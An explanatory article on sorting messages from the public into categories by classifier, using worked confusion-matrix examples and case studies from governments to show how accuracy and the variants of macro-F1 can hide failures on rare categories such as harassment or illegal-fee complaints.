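# Long-tailed text classification: does macro-F1 hide harm to rare categories?

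## How are messages from the public sorted, and how is the sorting scored?

Text classification means sorting written messages into a fixed list of categories by computer. Governments and companies use it when messages arrive faster than staff can read them. These messages include complaints about broken lifts, petitions, policy proposals, tips to the police and letters to benefits offices. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, counted more than 60,000 proposals on Brazil's national participation platform since 2023. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one classifier over about 2 million online messages a month and another over about 25,000 scanned letters a day. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *AI Appeals Processor*, found that staff at a government agency took 15 to 30 minutes to process each Russian-language appeal from a citizen, and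 that using a classifier to suggest a category cut this time by about half.

### From message to label

A classifier gives each category a score for a message, roughly an estimate of how likely the message is to belong there. Amsterdam's system for reports about streets and parks is a simple example. According to the *Reports public space* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of the algorithms it uses, the software splits a report into words and gives unusual words more weight, so "rubbish" counts for much more than "the". Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then turns the weighted words into a score for each category. The software assigns the category that fits best unless it is less than 40% certain, in which case a member of staff chooses. This 40% cutoff is called a threshold.

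Some classifiers have only two categories. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* tool checks messages from benefit claimants for signs of a risk of harm. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, weights what it finds, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability passes a threshold that DWP chose, a red flag appears on the caseworker's screen. A lower threshold would produce more flags, both correct and incorrect.

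Most of these systems give each message exactly one label, but they don't have to. The main example in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification*, a chapter from a 2008 textbook, is a collection of newswire articles that can each have several of 118 topics, or none. The usual approach there is to train 118 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per topic. Allowing several labels matters for letters from the public because people often want two things at once. Beskorovainyi read 100 appeals that the classifier had got wrong and found that 42 contained two intents, such as a report of a broken lift and a request to repair it. The system allowed only one label per appeal, so it could not have labelled those 42 fully correctly.

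### What the label is for

Routing is the most familiar use of sorting. Amsterdam's residents once had to pick a category for their own report from a long list, and wrong choices sometimes caused delays. Now software picks the category, which determines the department. Other Dutch municipalities share the system. The Algorithm Register's *Reports public space / Signals* entry for Waadhoeke, last changed in June 2026, lists it as in use there.

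A label can also set who gets an answer first, as DWP's red flags do. In its inventory of AI uses, the US Justice Department describes an FBI algorithm that scores incoming tips so that those with the highest priority come first in the queue for human review. The FBI's director has since written that every tip gets a "lead value", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*.

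The third use is statistics. Officials count the labels to gauge what the public is writing about. In Brazil, the labels are meant to help managers write reports and formal replies and to help the platform recommend proposals to citizens.

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* handles letters that did not arrive on a standard form. It first checks each letter for signs that the writer is vulnerable, under eight themes that include suicide and domestic abuse, and puts any letter that shows them on a daily list for trained staff. It then gives each remaining letter one of nine everyday themes, such as "change of address", which staff use to pass the letter to the right benefit team. Managers receive the totals for each theme as trend figures.

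Sorting starts from a list of categories, which seldom comes from the people who write the messages. The three types of appeal in Beskorovainyi's data (complaint, application, proposal) come from a Russian federal law, whose definitions overlap. Brazil's team adapted an existing government vocabulary. Ferreira and colleagues say it was chosen for its legitimacy and is distant from the language of citizens.

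### A few large categories and many small ones

Some categories receive more messages than others. The prevalence of a category is its share of all messages, and its support is the number of test messages that truly belong to it. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest category divided by that of the smallest. Beskorovainyi's test set is close to even, with 570 complaints, 540 applications and 390 proposals, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

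The Brazilian data look quite different. Ferreira and Rocha (2025), in *From Pre-labeling to Production*, report 8,150 training examples in 36 categories. The largest category has 1,642 examples, and the ratio of largest to smallest is 234 to 1, so the smallest has seven. This pattern, in which a few categories hold most of the messages and many hold very few, is called a long tail. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, call the large categories the "head" and the rest the "tail". Here, a rare category is one in the tail, with few training examples.

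A category can have many examples and still be rare. DWP built its urgency tool from 53,635 urgent messages and 5.35 million non-urgent ones. That is far more urgent messages than Brazil has for all 36 subjects combined, but they made up only about 1% of the data. Urgent messages must be an even smaller share of everything claimants write, because the 5.35 million were only a random sample of the non-urgent messages.

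### Training data, test data and reference labels

Most classifiers learn from past messages that have already been labeled. The software adjusts its weights until its scores fit those labels as well as they can. Amsterdam began with 300,000 old reports. When staff move a report to the correct category, the correction goes into the next round of training.

The test data are messages held back from training and used only to measure the result. DWP held back 20% of its messages. Beskorovainyi split 10,000 appeals into 7,000 for training, 1,500 for the final test and 1,500 (a validation set) for decisions during development, such as when to stop training. A classifier can do well on its training messages by fitting their quirks, so its score on them doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. According to the Stanford NLP chapter, a developer who tries many settings and keeps whichever scores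 best on the test data has tuned the system to those data, and should expect much lower accuracy on new messages.

DWP tested its letter scanner on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted letters before putting it into service. Once it was running, people checked its output every day.

Scoring a classifier also requires a reference label for each test message, which is the label that counts as correct. Researchers often call it the "gold standard" or "ground truth", but a person or program assigned it, and it can be wrong. Operators labelled the Russian-language appeals during their ordinary work, and a panel of three experts then checked and corrected the labels. The operators' labels matched the corrected ones 67% of the time. This figure may overstate the operators' accuracy, because the experts started from the operators' labels instead of labelling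 the messages from scratch.

DWP took its reference labels from support agents, who had flagged urgent messages by hand but only when they contained particular key words. An urgent message without those words may therefore be labelled non-urgent, and if the classifier flags it, the test counts that as a mistake.

In Brazil, a language model labelled both the training and test data. Six months later, three experts labelled a sample of 200 messages without seeing the model's labels. At least two experts agreed on a label for 159 of them, and the model's label matched theirs on about half of those.

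### One matrix, worked through

Suppose a housing association sorts tenants' messages into repairs, rent and harassment, and tests its classifier on 100 messages, one label each. By the reference labels, 80 are about repairs, 15 about rent and 5 about harassment, an imbalance ratio of 16 to 1. A confusion matrix sets the reference labels against the labels that the classifier assigned:

| Reference label | Assigned: repairs | Assigned: rent | Assigned: harassment | Support |
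|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 76 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Rent | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Harassment | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total assigned | 82 | 15 | 3 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Every other cell holds a particular kind of error; the 3 in the harassment row, for example, are harassment messages that ended up with repairs. (Some authors turn the table round. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the assigned labels in the rows, so it pays to check before reading one.)

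**Accuracy** is the share of all messages with the right label: (76 + 12 + 2) / 100 = 0.90.

The other scores use three counts for each category. True positives (TP) are messages that belong in the category and were put there. False negatives (FN) belong there but were put elsewhere, and false positives (FP) were put there but belong elsewhere. For harassment, TP = 2, FN = 3 and FP = 1.

- Precision is the share of the messages assigned to a category that truly belong there, TP / (TP + FP). For harassment it is 2/3, or 0.67.
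- Recall is the share of the category's true messages that the classifier finds, TP / (TP + FN), here 2/5 or 0.40. The miss rate is whatever remains, 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here it is 4/8, or 0.50. The harmonic mean sits nearer the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does (0.53 in this case).

The same sums for all three categories give:

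| Category | Support | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Rent | 15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Harassment | 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Precision and recall can differ much more than this. In 2024, DWP's urgency tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%, meaning it flagged about four in five of the messages labelled urgent, and about one in seven of its flags was right. Its precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.26.

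Developers rarely do these calculations by hand. The *classification_report* function in scikit-learn, a widely used free software library, prints a table much like the one above. If a classifier never assigns a category, that category's precision is zero divided by zero, and by default the function reports it as 0 and prints a warning.

### Three ways to average

With 36 categories nobody wants to quote 36 F1 scores, so developers combine them.

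**Macro-F1** is the average of the categories' F1 scores, with each category counted equally regardless of size. Here it is (0.938 + 0.800 + 0.500) / 3 = 0.746.

**Weighted F1** multiplies each category's F1 by that category's share of the test messages and adds the results. Here, that gives 0.80 × 0.938 + 0.15 × 0.800 + 0.05 × 0.500, or about 0.90.

**Micro-F1** pools the counts from all categories and computes a single F1 from the totals. The three categories together have 90 true positives, 10 false positives (6 + 3 + 1) and 10 false negatives (4 + 3 + 3), so micro-F1 is 180 / (180 + 10 + 10) = 0.90, the same as the accuracy.

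When each message has one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy. A misfiled message counts twice, as a false negative for the category it belongs to and as a false positive for the category it was put in, so pooled false positives and pooled false negatives both equal the number of errors. Pooled precision and pooled recall are therefore both the number of correct messages divided by the total, and so is their harmonic mean, micro-F1. For this reason, scikit-learn's table for ordinary single-label tests shows accuracy instead of the micro average.

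When a message can have several labels, micro-F1 no longer equals accuracy, because a classifier can miss a label without assigning a wrong one, and every correct "no" counts towards accuracy but not towards F1. The Stanford NLP chapter has an example with two categories and 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on each. Together, the two categories have 100 true positives, 20 false positives, 20 false negatives and 1,860 true negatives. Accuracy is 98%, but micro-F1 is 0.83.

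The names of these averages are used inconsistently. Opitz points out that "macro F1" can refer to two different formulas. One is the average of F1 scores above. The other averages precision and recall over the categories, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. For the housing association, the first gives 0.746 and the second 0.755, but the gap can reach 0.5. Opitz checked 42 overview papers for classification contests, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their score. Amsterdam's register entry gives one score, 0.88, under the name "macro-weighted F1", which could mean either the macro or the weighted average. For the housing association, those are 0.75 and 0.90. From here on, macro-F1 means the plain average of the categories' F1 scores.

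### The question

The housing association's classifier filed 90 of 100 messages correctly but sent three of the five harassment messages to the boiler repair staff. A result like this raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether an average, macro-F1 in particular, hides a failure on a rare category from the people who rely on the score. The second is whether the failure harms anyone, starting with the tenants who wrote those three messages.

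## Why are some categories rare, and why do classifiers miss them?

Only five of the housing association's 100 test messages were labelled as harassment. Few of its tenants may suffer harassment, or many may suffer it but few write in. The association's category list may also split these messages among several narrow categories, or staff may file some of them under "other". The support is five in every case, but the cause matters because collecting more messages won't fix a badly designed category list.

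### Uncommon problems and unreported ones

Ariyanto, Alzami and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Extreme Class Imbalance in Multilingual Complaint Classification Using XLM-RoBERTa*, studied 53,877 complaints from the provincial government's online platform in Central Java, Indonesia. The largest of the 18 categories, infrastructure, has 17,935 complaints, and the smallest, illegal fees demanded by officials, has 79, a ratio of 227 to 1. Ariyanto and colleagues think that citizens tend to report physical, visible problems more often than administrative ones. If they are right, the number of complaints about illegal fees is a poor guide to how many people paid them.

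A category's share of the data can also shrink while its count grows. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about lenders, banks and credit bureaus, and consumers choose the category themselves on its form. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received 6,635,408 complaints in 2025, of which 5,806,844 (88%) were about credit or consumer reporting. The smallest category, deposit advances, had 899, a ratio of about 6,459 to 1. Payday loans had 3,513 complaints, 73% above the average for the previous two years, but their share of all complaints fell from about 0.08% to 0.05% because credit reporting complaints grew much faster.

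In 2019, credit reporting made up about 44% of complaints. The CFPB attributes the growth partly to people who use language models and AI agents to flood it with duplicate and spurious filings. It's hard to know how much of the growth this explains. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, but one credit bureau, itself a subject of the complaints, made more than 90% of those returns.

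Gao, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Distributional sentiment modeling and anomaly detection for consumer complaint assessment*, give a lower share for credit reporting, 73% (1,662,544 of 2,280,111 complaints filed between September 2023 and June 2026). Their total for almost three years is far below the CFPB's total for 2025 alone, probably because they worked with complaints whose text the CFPB had published, which it does only if the writer agrees. Anyone training a text classifier on this database would face the same restriction, so the imbalance in the training data may not match the imbalance in the complaints the CFPB receives.

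Complaint counts are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compares nine fraud cases for which the US Federal Trade Commission had lists of both victims and complaints. One company had 12.3 million victims and drew 4,271 complaints, while a money-transfer fraud had 2,641 victims and drew 289. The first fraud had about 4,700 times as many victims but only about 15 times as many complaints. The size of the loss probably explains much of this, since victims lost less than $100 on average in the first case and about $500 in the second.

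Complaint rates also depend on who the victims are. Raval found that complaints relative to victims fall by 61% as the Black share of an area's population goes from 0 to 100%, and by 43% for the Hispanic share. (These figures compare postal areas, not individuals.) The gap appeared even in cases where people had lost thousands of dollars, so it is unlikely that victims just didn't know where to complain. Raw counts can hide this gap. In a separate working paper on millions of complaints, Raval found more complaints per head in heavily Black communities. Both findings can be true if fraud is common enough there to outweigh the lower rate of complaining.

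City services have the same difficulty. If a parks department hears of few fallen trees in a district, either few trees fell or few people called. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove that nobody can tell which from the reports alone without using duplicates. Once a first report shows that a problem exists, they count the further reports that arrive before an inspector does, up to a time limit, and divide that count by the total waiting time. The result is the reporting rate, λ, and the average delay before somebody first reports a problem is 1/λ.

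They applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. After adjusting for the kind of incident, they found that people in downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of people in Queens. Reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. Under their model, the chance that a problem lasting a time T never draws a report is e^(−λT). If a fallen branch draws three reports on average in one district and one in another, about 5% of branches would go unreported in the first and 37% in the second.

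A study of heating complaints in the same city supports the same conclusion, but its numbers are weaker. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, used the features of about 140,000 apartment buildings to predict which ones would break the city's heating and hot-water rules. In 19,317 of them (13.8%), the model predicted a violation but nobody had complained. Many of those buildings probably had no violation, since the city had recorded violations in only 5% of buildings between 2013 and 2016 and the model's accuracy was 75%. The differences between neighbourhoods are more informative. Neighbourhoods with predicted violations but no complaints had lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment and more residents with limited English than those where tenants complained although the model predicted no violation.

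None of this research is about text classifiers, so applying it to them requires a further inference. If a problem mostly affects people who seldom complain, or costs each of them too little to be worth a letter, its category will contain far fewer complaints than there are people affected.

### Rarity made by the list

When there are many categories, some will be rare no matter how many messages arrive. *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) describes a classifier with 2,911 categories. Almost a third have fewer than 10 examples, and only about 250 have more than 100.

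Some categories look rare because their records are split across several names. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Models of Classifying Residential Requests for Smart Dispatching*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2019) classified Chinese-language requests from city residents by the department that should handle them. The original records often included a place in the department's name, so one department in two districts counted as two categories. Removing the place names and matching abbreviations to full names left 157 departments for 645,924 requests. Even then, 101 of the 157 had fewer than 1,000 requests each, or less than about 0.15% of the total. The researchers had also discarded nearly a quarter of the original 849,861 records because they were marked invalid or named no department. A department whose requests were often discarded would look rarer than it was.

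Category lists also go out of date. The CFPB reduced the number of financial products on its complaint form from 12 to 9 (*Summary of product and sub-product changes*, 2017) and revised the list again in August 2023. The CFPB's *Release notes* explain that its database keeps the category each person chose from the options available at the time. A category that the bureau drops therefore stays in the data but gains no new complaints, while its replacement starts with none. Gao and colleagues began their sample a week after the 2023 revision mainly to avoid mixing the two lists.

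A catch-all "other" category can also take examples from rare categories. In Central Java, "other" holds 2,068 complaints and is larger than 12 of the 17 named categories. If staff file a complaint about a cultural festival there instead of under tourism and culture, which has only 248 complaints, the rare category loses an example and the classifier trains on a mislabeled one. Ariyanto and colleagues found that their classifier often sent tourism complaints to "other" when the mention of tourism was brief, but they didn't measure how often staff had done the same.

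### What training does with a small category

Training reduces a number called the loss, which is usually cross-entropy. Each training message adds an amount equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the message's reference label. A message adds about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

Every message counts equally in the total loss, so a category with few messages has little effect on it. Ariyanto and colleagues trained on 37,713 complaints, of which about 12,550 were about infrastructure and about 55 about illegal fees. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on every illegal-fee complaint, those 55 complaints add about 253 to the loss. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.85 on the infrastructure complaints, raising that to 0.87 would cut the loss by about 292. This small improvement on infrastructure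 would reduce the loss more than classifying every illegal-fee complaint perfectly. Training can improve both categories, but the large one has far more influence on how the weights change.

The same thing happens update by update. Ariyanto and colleagues' classifiers changed their weights after every 16 complaints, and only about one batch in 43 would include a complaint about illegal fees. An update on such a batch raises that category's score, while updates on the other batches lower it slightly because all their complaints belong elsewhere. In a simple classifier such as logistic regression, each category can have an adjustable baseline. If p is the probability the classifier gives to a category, each complaint in that category raises its baseline in proportion to 1 − p, and every other complaint lowers it in proportion to p. These changes cancel out when the average p over all training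 complaints equals the category's share of them, here about 0.15%. The baseline therefore correctly reflects that almost no complaints are about illegal fees.

Fifty-five examples also leave out most of the ways people might describe an illegal fee. Suppose that 2% of the people who write about one use a particular phrase. The chance that none of 55 examples contains it is 0.98^55, or about 33%. With seven examples the chance is 87%, and with 500 it is almost zero. In Chen and colleagues' data, new words kept appearing even after tens of thousands of examples. Their first 40,000 training requests contained 19,607 different words, and doubling the number of requests raised this to 32,698.

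A small imbalance ratio doesn't guarantee that rare categories have enough training examples. Nimasari, Saraswati and Lutfina (2026), in *Improving Multi-Class Public Complaint Classification with LSTM, Word2Vec, and Random Oversampling*, sorted complaints to an Indonesian local government among 31 agencies. The ratio was only 24 to 1, but the largest agency had 288 training complaints, so the smallest had about 12.

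Many current classifiers start from a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, so they can make some use of phrases that never occur in the labelled examples. According to Henning and colleagues, such models often do better on rare categories than older methods but haven't solved the problem. In the Central Java data, the pretrained model had an F1 of zero on the rarest category, illegal fees, while an older method based on word counts had 0.10.

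Henning and colleagues cite an experiment by Tänzer and colleagues, who trained models to find names of people, places and so on in text, with thousands of examples of the common categories. The models needed at least 25 examples of a rare category to predict it at all and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. Ariyanto and colleagues put the boundary between too few examples and enough at about 200 for their own data. I wouldn't rely on either estimate. The estimate of 200 is based on a single category with fewer examples than that, which had only 12 test complaints, and among the larger categories, one with 380 complaints did much worse than one with 248.

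### Why the most probable label is often the wrong one

A classifier that had learned the wording of every category perfectly would still misfile some messages from rare categories, because it also takes into account how common each category is. Chen and colleagues describe the simplest version, naive Bayes, which multiplies each category's prevalence by the probability of seeing the message's words in that category, then chooses the category with the highest result. Neural networks don't do this multiplication explicitly, but cross-entropy training steers them towards the same probabilities.

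A classifier can miss a rare category even when a message contains a strong clue for it. On Brazil's participation platform, the largest category is 234 times the size of the smallest. If a phrase is 20 times likelier in the smallest category than in the largest, the odds for a message containing it are still 234 to 20, or 11.7 to 1, in favour of the largest category, so the classifier files the message there.

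Suppose there are 23,400 common messages and 100 rare ones, and that the phrase appears in 1% of the common messages and 20% of the rare ones. That makes 234 common messages and 20 rare ones containing the phrase. Assigning all 254 to the common category gets 234 right, while assigning them all to the rare category gets only 20 right. A classifier that has only this phrase to go on therefore gets the highest accuracy by misfiling all 20 rare messages. At the CFPB's ratio for deposit advances, the odds against the rare category would be 323 to 1 even when the phrase appears.

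Choosing the most probable label is best if every error is equally bad. But if missing a rare message is more than 11.7 times as bad as wrongly sending a common one to the rare category, it's better to label all 254 messages as rare, or at least have someone read them.

A second clue can change the result. If another phrase is also 20 times as likely in the rare category, and the two are independent, the combined evidence is 400 to 1, which is enough to overcome the 234 to 1 odds against that category. In practice, clues overlap. A tenant who writes "threatened" is also more likely to write "afraid", so the second clue usually adds less than a factor of 20. Still, a long and explicit message has a much better chance of being classified correctly than one that is short or only hints at the problem.

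More data of the same kind helps with only part of this. Doubling the number of messages gives the classifier more examples of rare wording, but the common category is still 234 times larger. When Chen and colleagues doubled their training requests from 40,000 to 80,000, their best model's share of requests sent to the right department rose from 75.4% to 78.7%. Its recall, averaged equally across departments, rose from 38.9% to 44.4%, so it still missed more than half of a department's requests on average.

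### Is it imbalance or ambiguity?

The size of the common category mattered in that example only because the phrase appears in both categories. If it never appeared in a common message, a single occurrence would identify the rare category at any ratio. If the two categories were the same size, the rare label would be right about 95% of the time for a message containing the phrase. Imbalance therefore harms the smaller category when its wording overlaps with that of the larger one. Henning and colleagues also note that overlap makes the effects of imbalance worse.

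Some errors come from overlap alone, though, and would remain if every category had a million examples. The results from Central Java help to separate the two. These are scores for the pretrained model without any correction for imbalance:

| Category | Complaints in the data | Complaints in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 17,935 | 2,691 | 0.90 |
| Health | 2,242 | 337 | 0.79 |
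| Other | 2,068 | 310 | 0.21 |
| Agriculture | 878 | 132 | 0.82 |
| Disasters | 743 | 112 | 0.66 |
| Regional development | 380 | 57 | 0.12 |
| Tourism and culture | 248 | 37 | 0.46 |
| Illegal fees | 79 | 12 | 0.00 |

Health and "other" are almost the same size, but health scores 0.79 and "other" scores 0.21. Agriculture has fewer than half as many complaints as either and scores higher than both. Farmers write about fertiliser and harvests, and hardly anyone else does, whereas "other" has no vocabulary of its own. Beskorovainyi found a similar but milder pattern in Russian-language data. In a second task, which sorted appeals by subject, "miscellaneous" had the lowest F1 of the seven subjects, at 71%, and housing and utilities had the highest, at 84%.

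Ariyanto and colleagues go further and argue that similarity of meaning causes more errors than category size does. They cite the five most frequent confusions, such as infrastructure complaints filed as disasters (93 cases). I don't think the list can show this. All five confusions involve complaints that belong to infrastructure or social affairs, the two largest categories, which would fill such a list even if their error rates were low. The 93 cases are only 3.5% of the infrastructure complaints. The list also comes from a version of the model that the team had adjusted to favour small categories, and that adjustment would itself push infrastructure complaints towards disasters. The F1 scores in the table are better evidence for their view.

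The Russian-language appeals are the clearest case of ambiguity, because imbalance can hardly be the cause. The three types of appeal are similar in size, and the smallest, proposals, had the highest recall (81%, against 76% for applications). Of the 330 errors, 158 were confusions between complaints and applications. Under the law, an application can report a violation, and a complaint asks for the protection of a violated right, so many letters fit both definitions. The CFPB's categories also overlap. Its *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023) lists "Federal student loan debt" among the kinds of debt that a collector might be chasing, but student loans are also a separate category, so a borrower contacted by a collector about a federal student loan could reasonably pick either.

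Messages with two subjects combine both problems. One complaint from Central Java said that instant noodles sent as aid to flood victims were about to expire. Its reference label was disasters, but the classifier chose social affairs with a confidence of 0.88. Ariyanto and colleagues attribute this error to a shortage of training data, but the complaint concerns both a flood and welfare, and another hundred flood complaints might not have changed the result. Both categories fit, and the imbalance decides between them, since social affairs has 9,074 complaints and disasters has 743. In another example, a citizen asks why property tax is higher in one district than in others. The reference label was regional development, but the classifier chose finance and assets, which looks like the better answer.

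Beskorovainyi's view that no single-label classifier can resolve the appeals with two intents may be slightly too strong. The three experts agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), although Beskorovainyi gives few details of how this agreement was measured. They may have shared a convention for deciding which intent comes first, and a classifier could learn that convention from enough examples. But the test would then count the appeal as correctly classified even though one of the citizen's two intents had no label.

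## What do accuracy and macro-F1 each conceal?

Accuracy, the share of messages classified correctly, is the average of the categories' recalls, weighted by prevalence. For the housing association, it is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.90. Harassment has a weight of only 0.05, so accuracy would have been 0.93 if the classifier had found all five harassment messages and 0.88 if it had found none.

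Accuracy gives smaller categories less weight. In a test set of about 8,000 complaints from Central Java, 12 concerned illegal fees, so finding all 12 instead of none would raise accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points. A classifier that labeled all of the CFPB's 2025 complaints as credit reporting would have been 88% accurate, but it would have misclassified all 3,513 complaints about payday loans.

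Accuracy is even less informative when software counts every yes-or-no decision as a separate answer. Prati (2026), in *aggmetrics*, gives the example of a classifier that misfiles every message in a test with ten categories. For each message, two of the ten decisions are wrong (a missing yes and a mistaken yes) and eight are correct noes, so the accuracy is 80%. With 36 categories it would be 94%.

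Like accuracy, weighted F1 can hide failures on rare categories, because it weights each category by its prevalence. Opitz also proves that an additional error can raise the score. Suppose a classifier labels all 10 rent messages correctly but labels all 90 repairs messages as harassment, a category with no messages in this test. Weighted F1 is 0.100. If we add an eleventh rent message and the classifier labels it as harassment too, weighted F1 rises to 0.104, because the extra message gives more weight to rent, the only category the classifier handles well. An extra error can raise the score only when weighted F1 is below 0.5, so this rarely matters in practice. Still, Opitz found no clear reason to choose weighted F1 over accuracy.

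### What macro-F1 makes visible

Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, describes a failure that barely showed in micro-F1. Kumar asked a language model, LLaDA-8B, to assign topics to about 1,000 Reuters newswire articles. An article could have more than one of the 20 possible topics, so micro-F1 isn't the same as accuracy here. The prompt listed all 20 topics and left 20 blanks for yes-or-no answers. For every article, the model put yes in the first blank, which was for "earn" (company earnings). Many of these answers were right because "earn" is a common topic.

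Micro-F1 was 0.416 and macro-F1 was 0.109. A macro-F1 of 0.109 across 20 topics means that their F1 scores add up to 2.18. "Earn" can contribute at most 1, so the other 19 topics had an average F1 between 0.06 and 0.11.

Kumar then asked about each topic in a separate prompt. Macro-F1 rose to 0.382, but micro-F1 fell slightly, to 0.406. Anyone who looked only at micro-F1 would have concluded that this fix had made the classifier a little worse.

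Kumar's results for two models trained in the ordinary way on about 7,800 labelled articles show that this can also happen without a broken prompt. RoBERTa had a micro-F1 of 0.894 and BERT had 0.835, a gap of six points, but their macro-F1 scores were 0.776 and 0.340, a gap of 44 points. Both models did well on the common topics, but BERT did badly on many of the others, and only the macro average makes this obvious.

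### One category among many

Macro-F1 is an average, so high scores in some categories can hide a failure in another. Nine categories with an F1 of 0.80 and one with an F1 of 0 have a macro-F1 of 0.72, the same as ten categories with an F1 of 0.72 each.

For *What does the public want their local government to hear?*, Ge, Krupnikov and colleagues (2025) transcribed 1,559 comments made at city council meetings in 15 Michigan cities, labelled 913 of them by hand, and trained classifiers to recognise ten local concerns, such as housing and policing. Logistic regression had an average F1 of 0.32. Its F1 was 0.73 for transit and parking and 0.62 for policing, but 0 for utility services and for the local economy. Policing and utility services had similar numbers of labelled comments (77 and 64), so a reader couldn't have guessed from the category sizes which one the classifier had failed on.

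The more categories there are, the less each one affects macro-F1. With 36 categories, as in Brazil, a category whose F1 falls from 0.6 to 0 lowers macro-F1 by 0.6 / 36, or about 0.017. The other 35 can cancel this out by gaining about 0.017 in F1 each. A drop of 0.017 is also easy to mistake for noise. When Kumar ran one version of the newswire classifier three times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of macro-F1 was 0.029.

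A developer can also change macro-F1 by changing which categories are averaged. Kumar scored only the 20 most common topics, although the full newswire collection has more than 100. Ge and colleagues' taxonomy has 14 local concerns, but their average covers only the ten most common, which leaves out fire services and libraries. In both cases, the average excludes the categories with the fewest examples.

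If the test set contains no messages from a category and the classifier never assigns that category, its F1 is 0 / 0. Prati lists four ways of handling this: leave the category out, count it as 0, count it as 1, or report the whole result as undefined. Suppose the housing association adds a fourth category, noise, with no test messages. The same classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.75 if the developer leaves noise out, 0.56 if noise counts as 0, and 0.81 if noise counts as 1.

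Leaving the category out also lets a single prediction change macro-F1 sharply. If the classifier sends one repairs message to noise instead of rent, the F1 for noise changes from undefined to 0, and macro-F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.57, even though the classifier still files 90 of the 100 messages correctly.

Then there are the two formulas that share the name macro-F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is never lower than the plain average of F1 scores, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every category. Their most extreme kind of example has two categories. The classifier finds all 100 messages in the first category but also puts 10,000 of the second category's 10,100 messages there:

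| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

The plain average of the F1 scores is 0.02, the same as the classifier's accuracy. The other formula gives 0.505 because it averages precision and recall separately, and each average includes one perfect score. A classifier can therefore get a respectable score with this formula by having high precision in some categories and high recall in others, without doing well in any of them.

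Long-tailed data tend to produce a milder version of this. A classifier that favours large categories often has higher precision than recall in the small ones, as the housing association's does for harassment (0.67 against 0.40). In Ge and colleagues' results for local concerns, logistic regression averaged 0.47 precision and 0.30 recall. The second formula would raise its macro-F1 from 0.32 to 0.36. Opitz and Burst also found that the choice of formula can change which of two classifiers scores higher, and they recommend the plain average.

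### Two systems for urgent messages

The problems so far come from averaging. Others are already present in the F1 score of a single category.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are urgent. System A finds nine of them and raises 50 false alarms. System B finds two and raises none. The first two columns of scores below are for this test. The last two are for a test of the same size with 1,000 urgent messages, where each system finds the same share of urgent messages as before and raises false alarms on the same share of the rest.

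| Measure | A, 10 urgent | B, 10 urgent | A, 1,000 urgent | B, 1,000 urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1 for urgent | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.920 |
| Macro-F1 (urgent and not urgent) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Macro recall (average recall of both) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

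With 10 urgent messages, B has the higher F1, macro-F1 and accuracy, although it misses eight of the ten. F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), weights false alarms and misses equally, and A made 51 errors while B made eight. Whether A's 50 false alarms are worse than B's seven additional misses depends on how much harm a miss does, which F1 doesn't take into account.

With 1,000 urgent messages, the ranking reverses. A's recall and its false-alarm rate of about 0.5% haven't changed, but the test now contains 100 times as many urgent messages for A to find and slightly fewer ordinary ones for it to flag by mistake, so its precision rises from 0.15 to 0.95. Even 15 urgent messages among the 10,000, instead of 10, would be enough to reverse the ranking, because A would have an F1 of 0.34 and B would still have 0.33.

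Developers often have to build test sets with a higher share of rare messages than occurs in practice, because otherwise there would be too few to score. DWP trained and tested its urgency tool on all its flagged urgent messages but only a random sample of the others. If its 15.3% precision was measured on such data, and the sample contained half of the non-urgent messages, caseworkers would see twice as many false alarms for every correct flag as the test showed, and precision would be about 8%.

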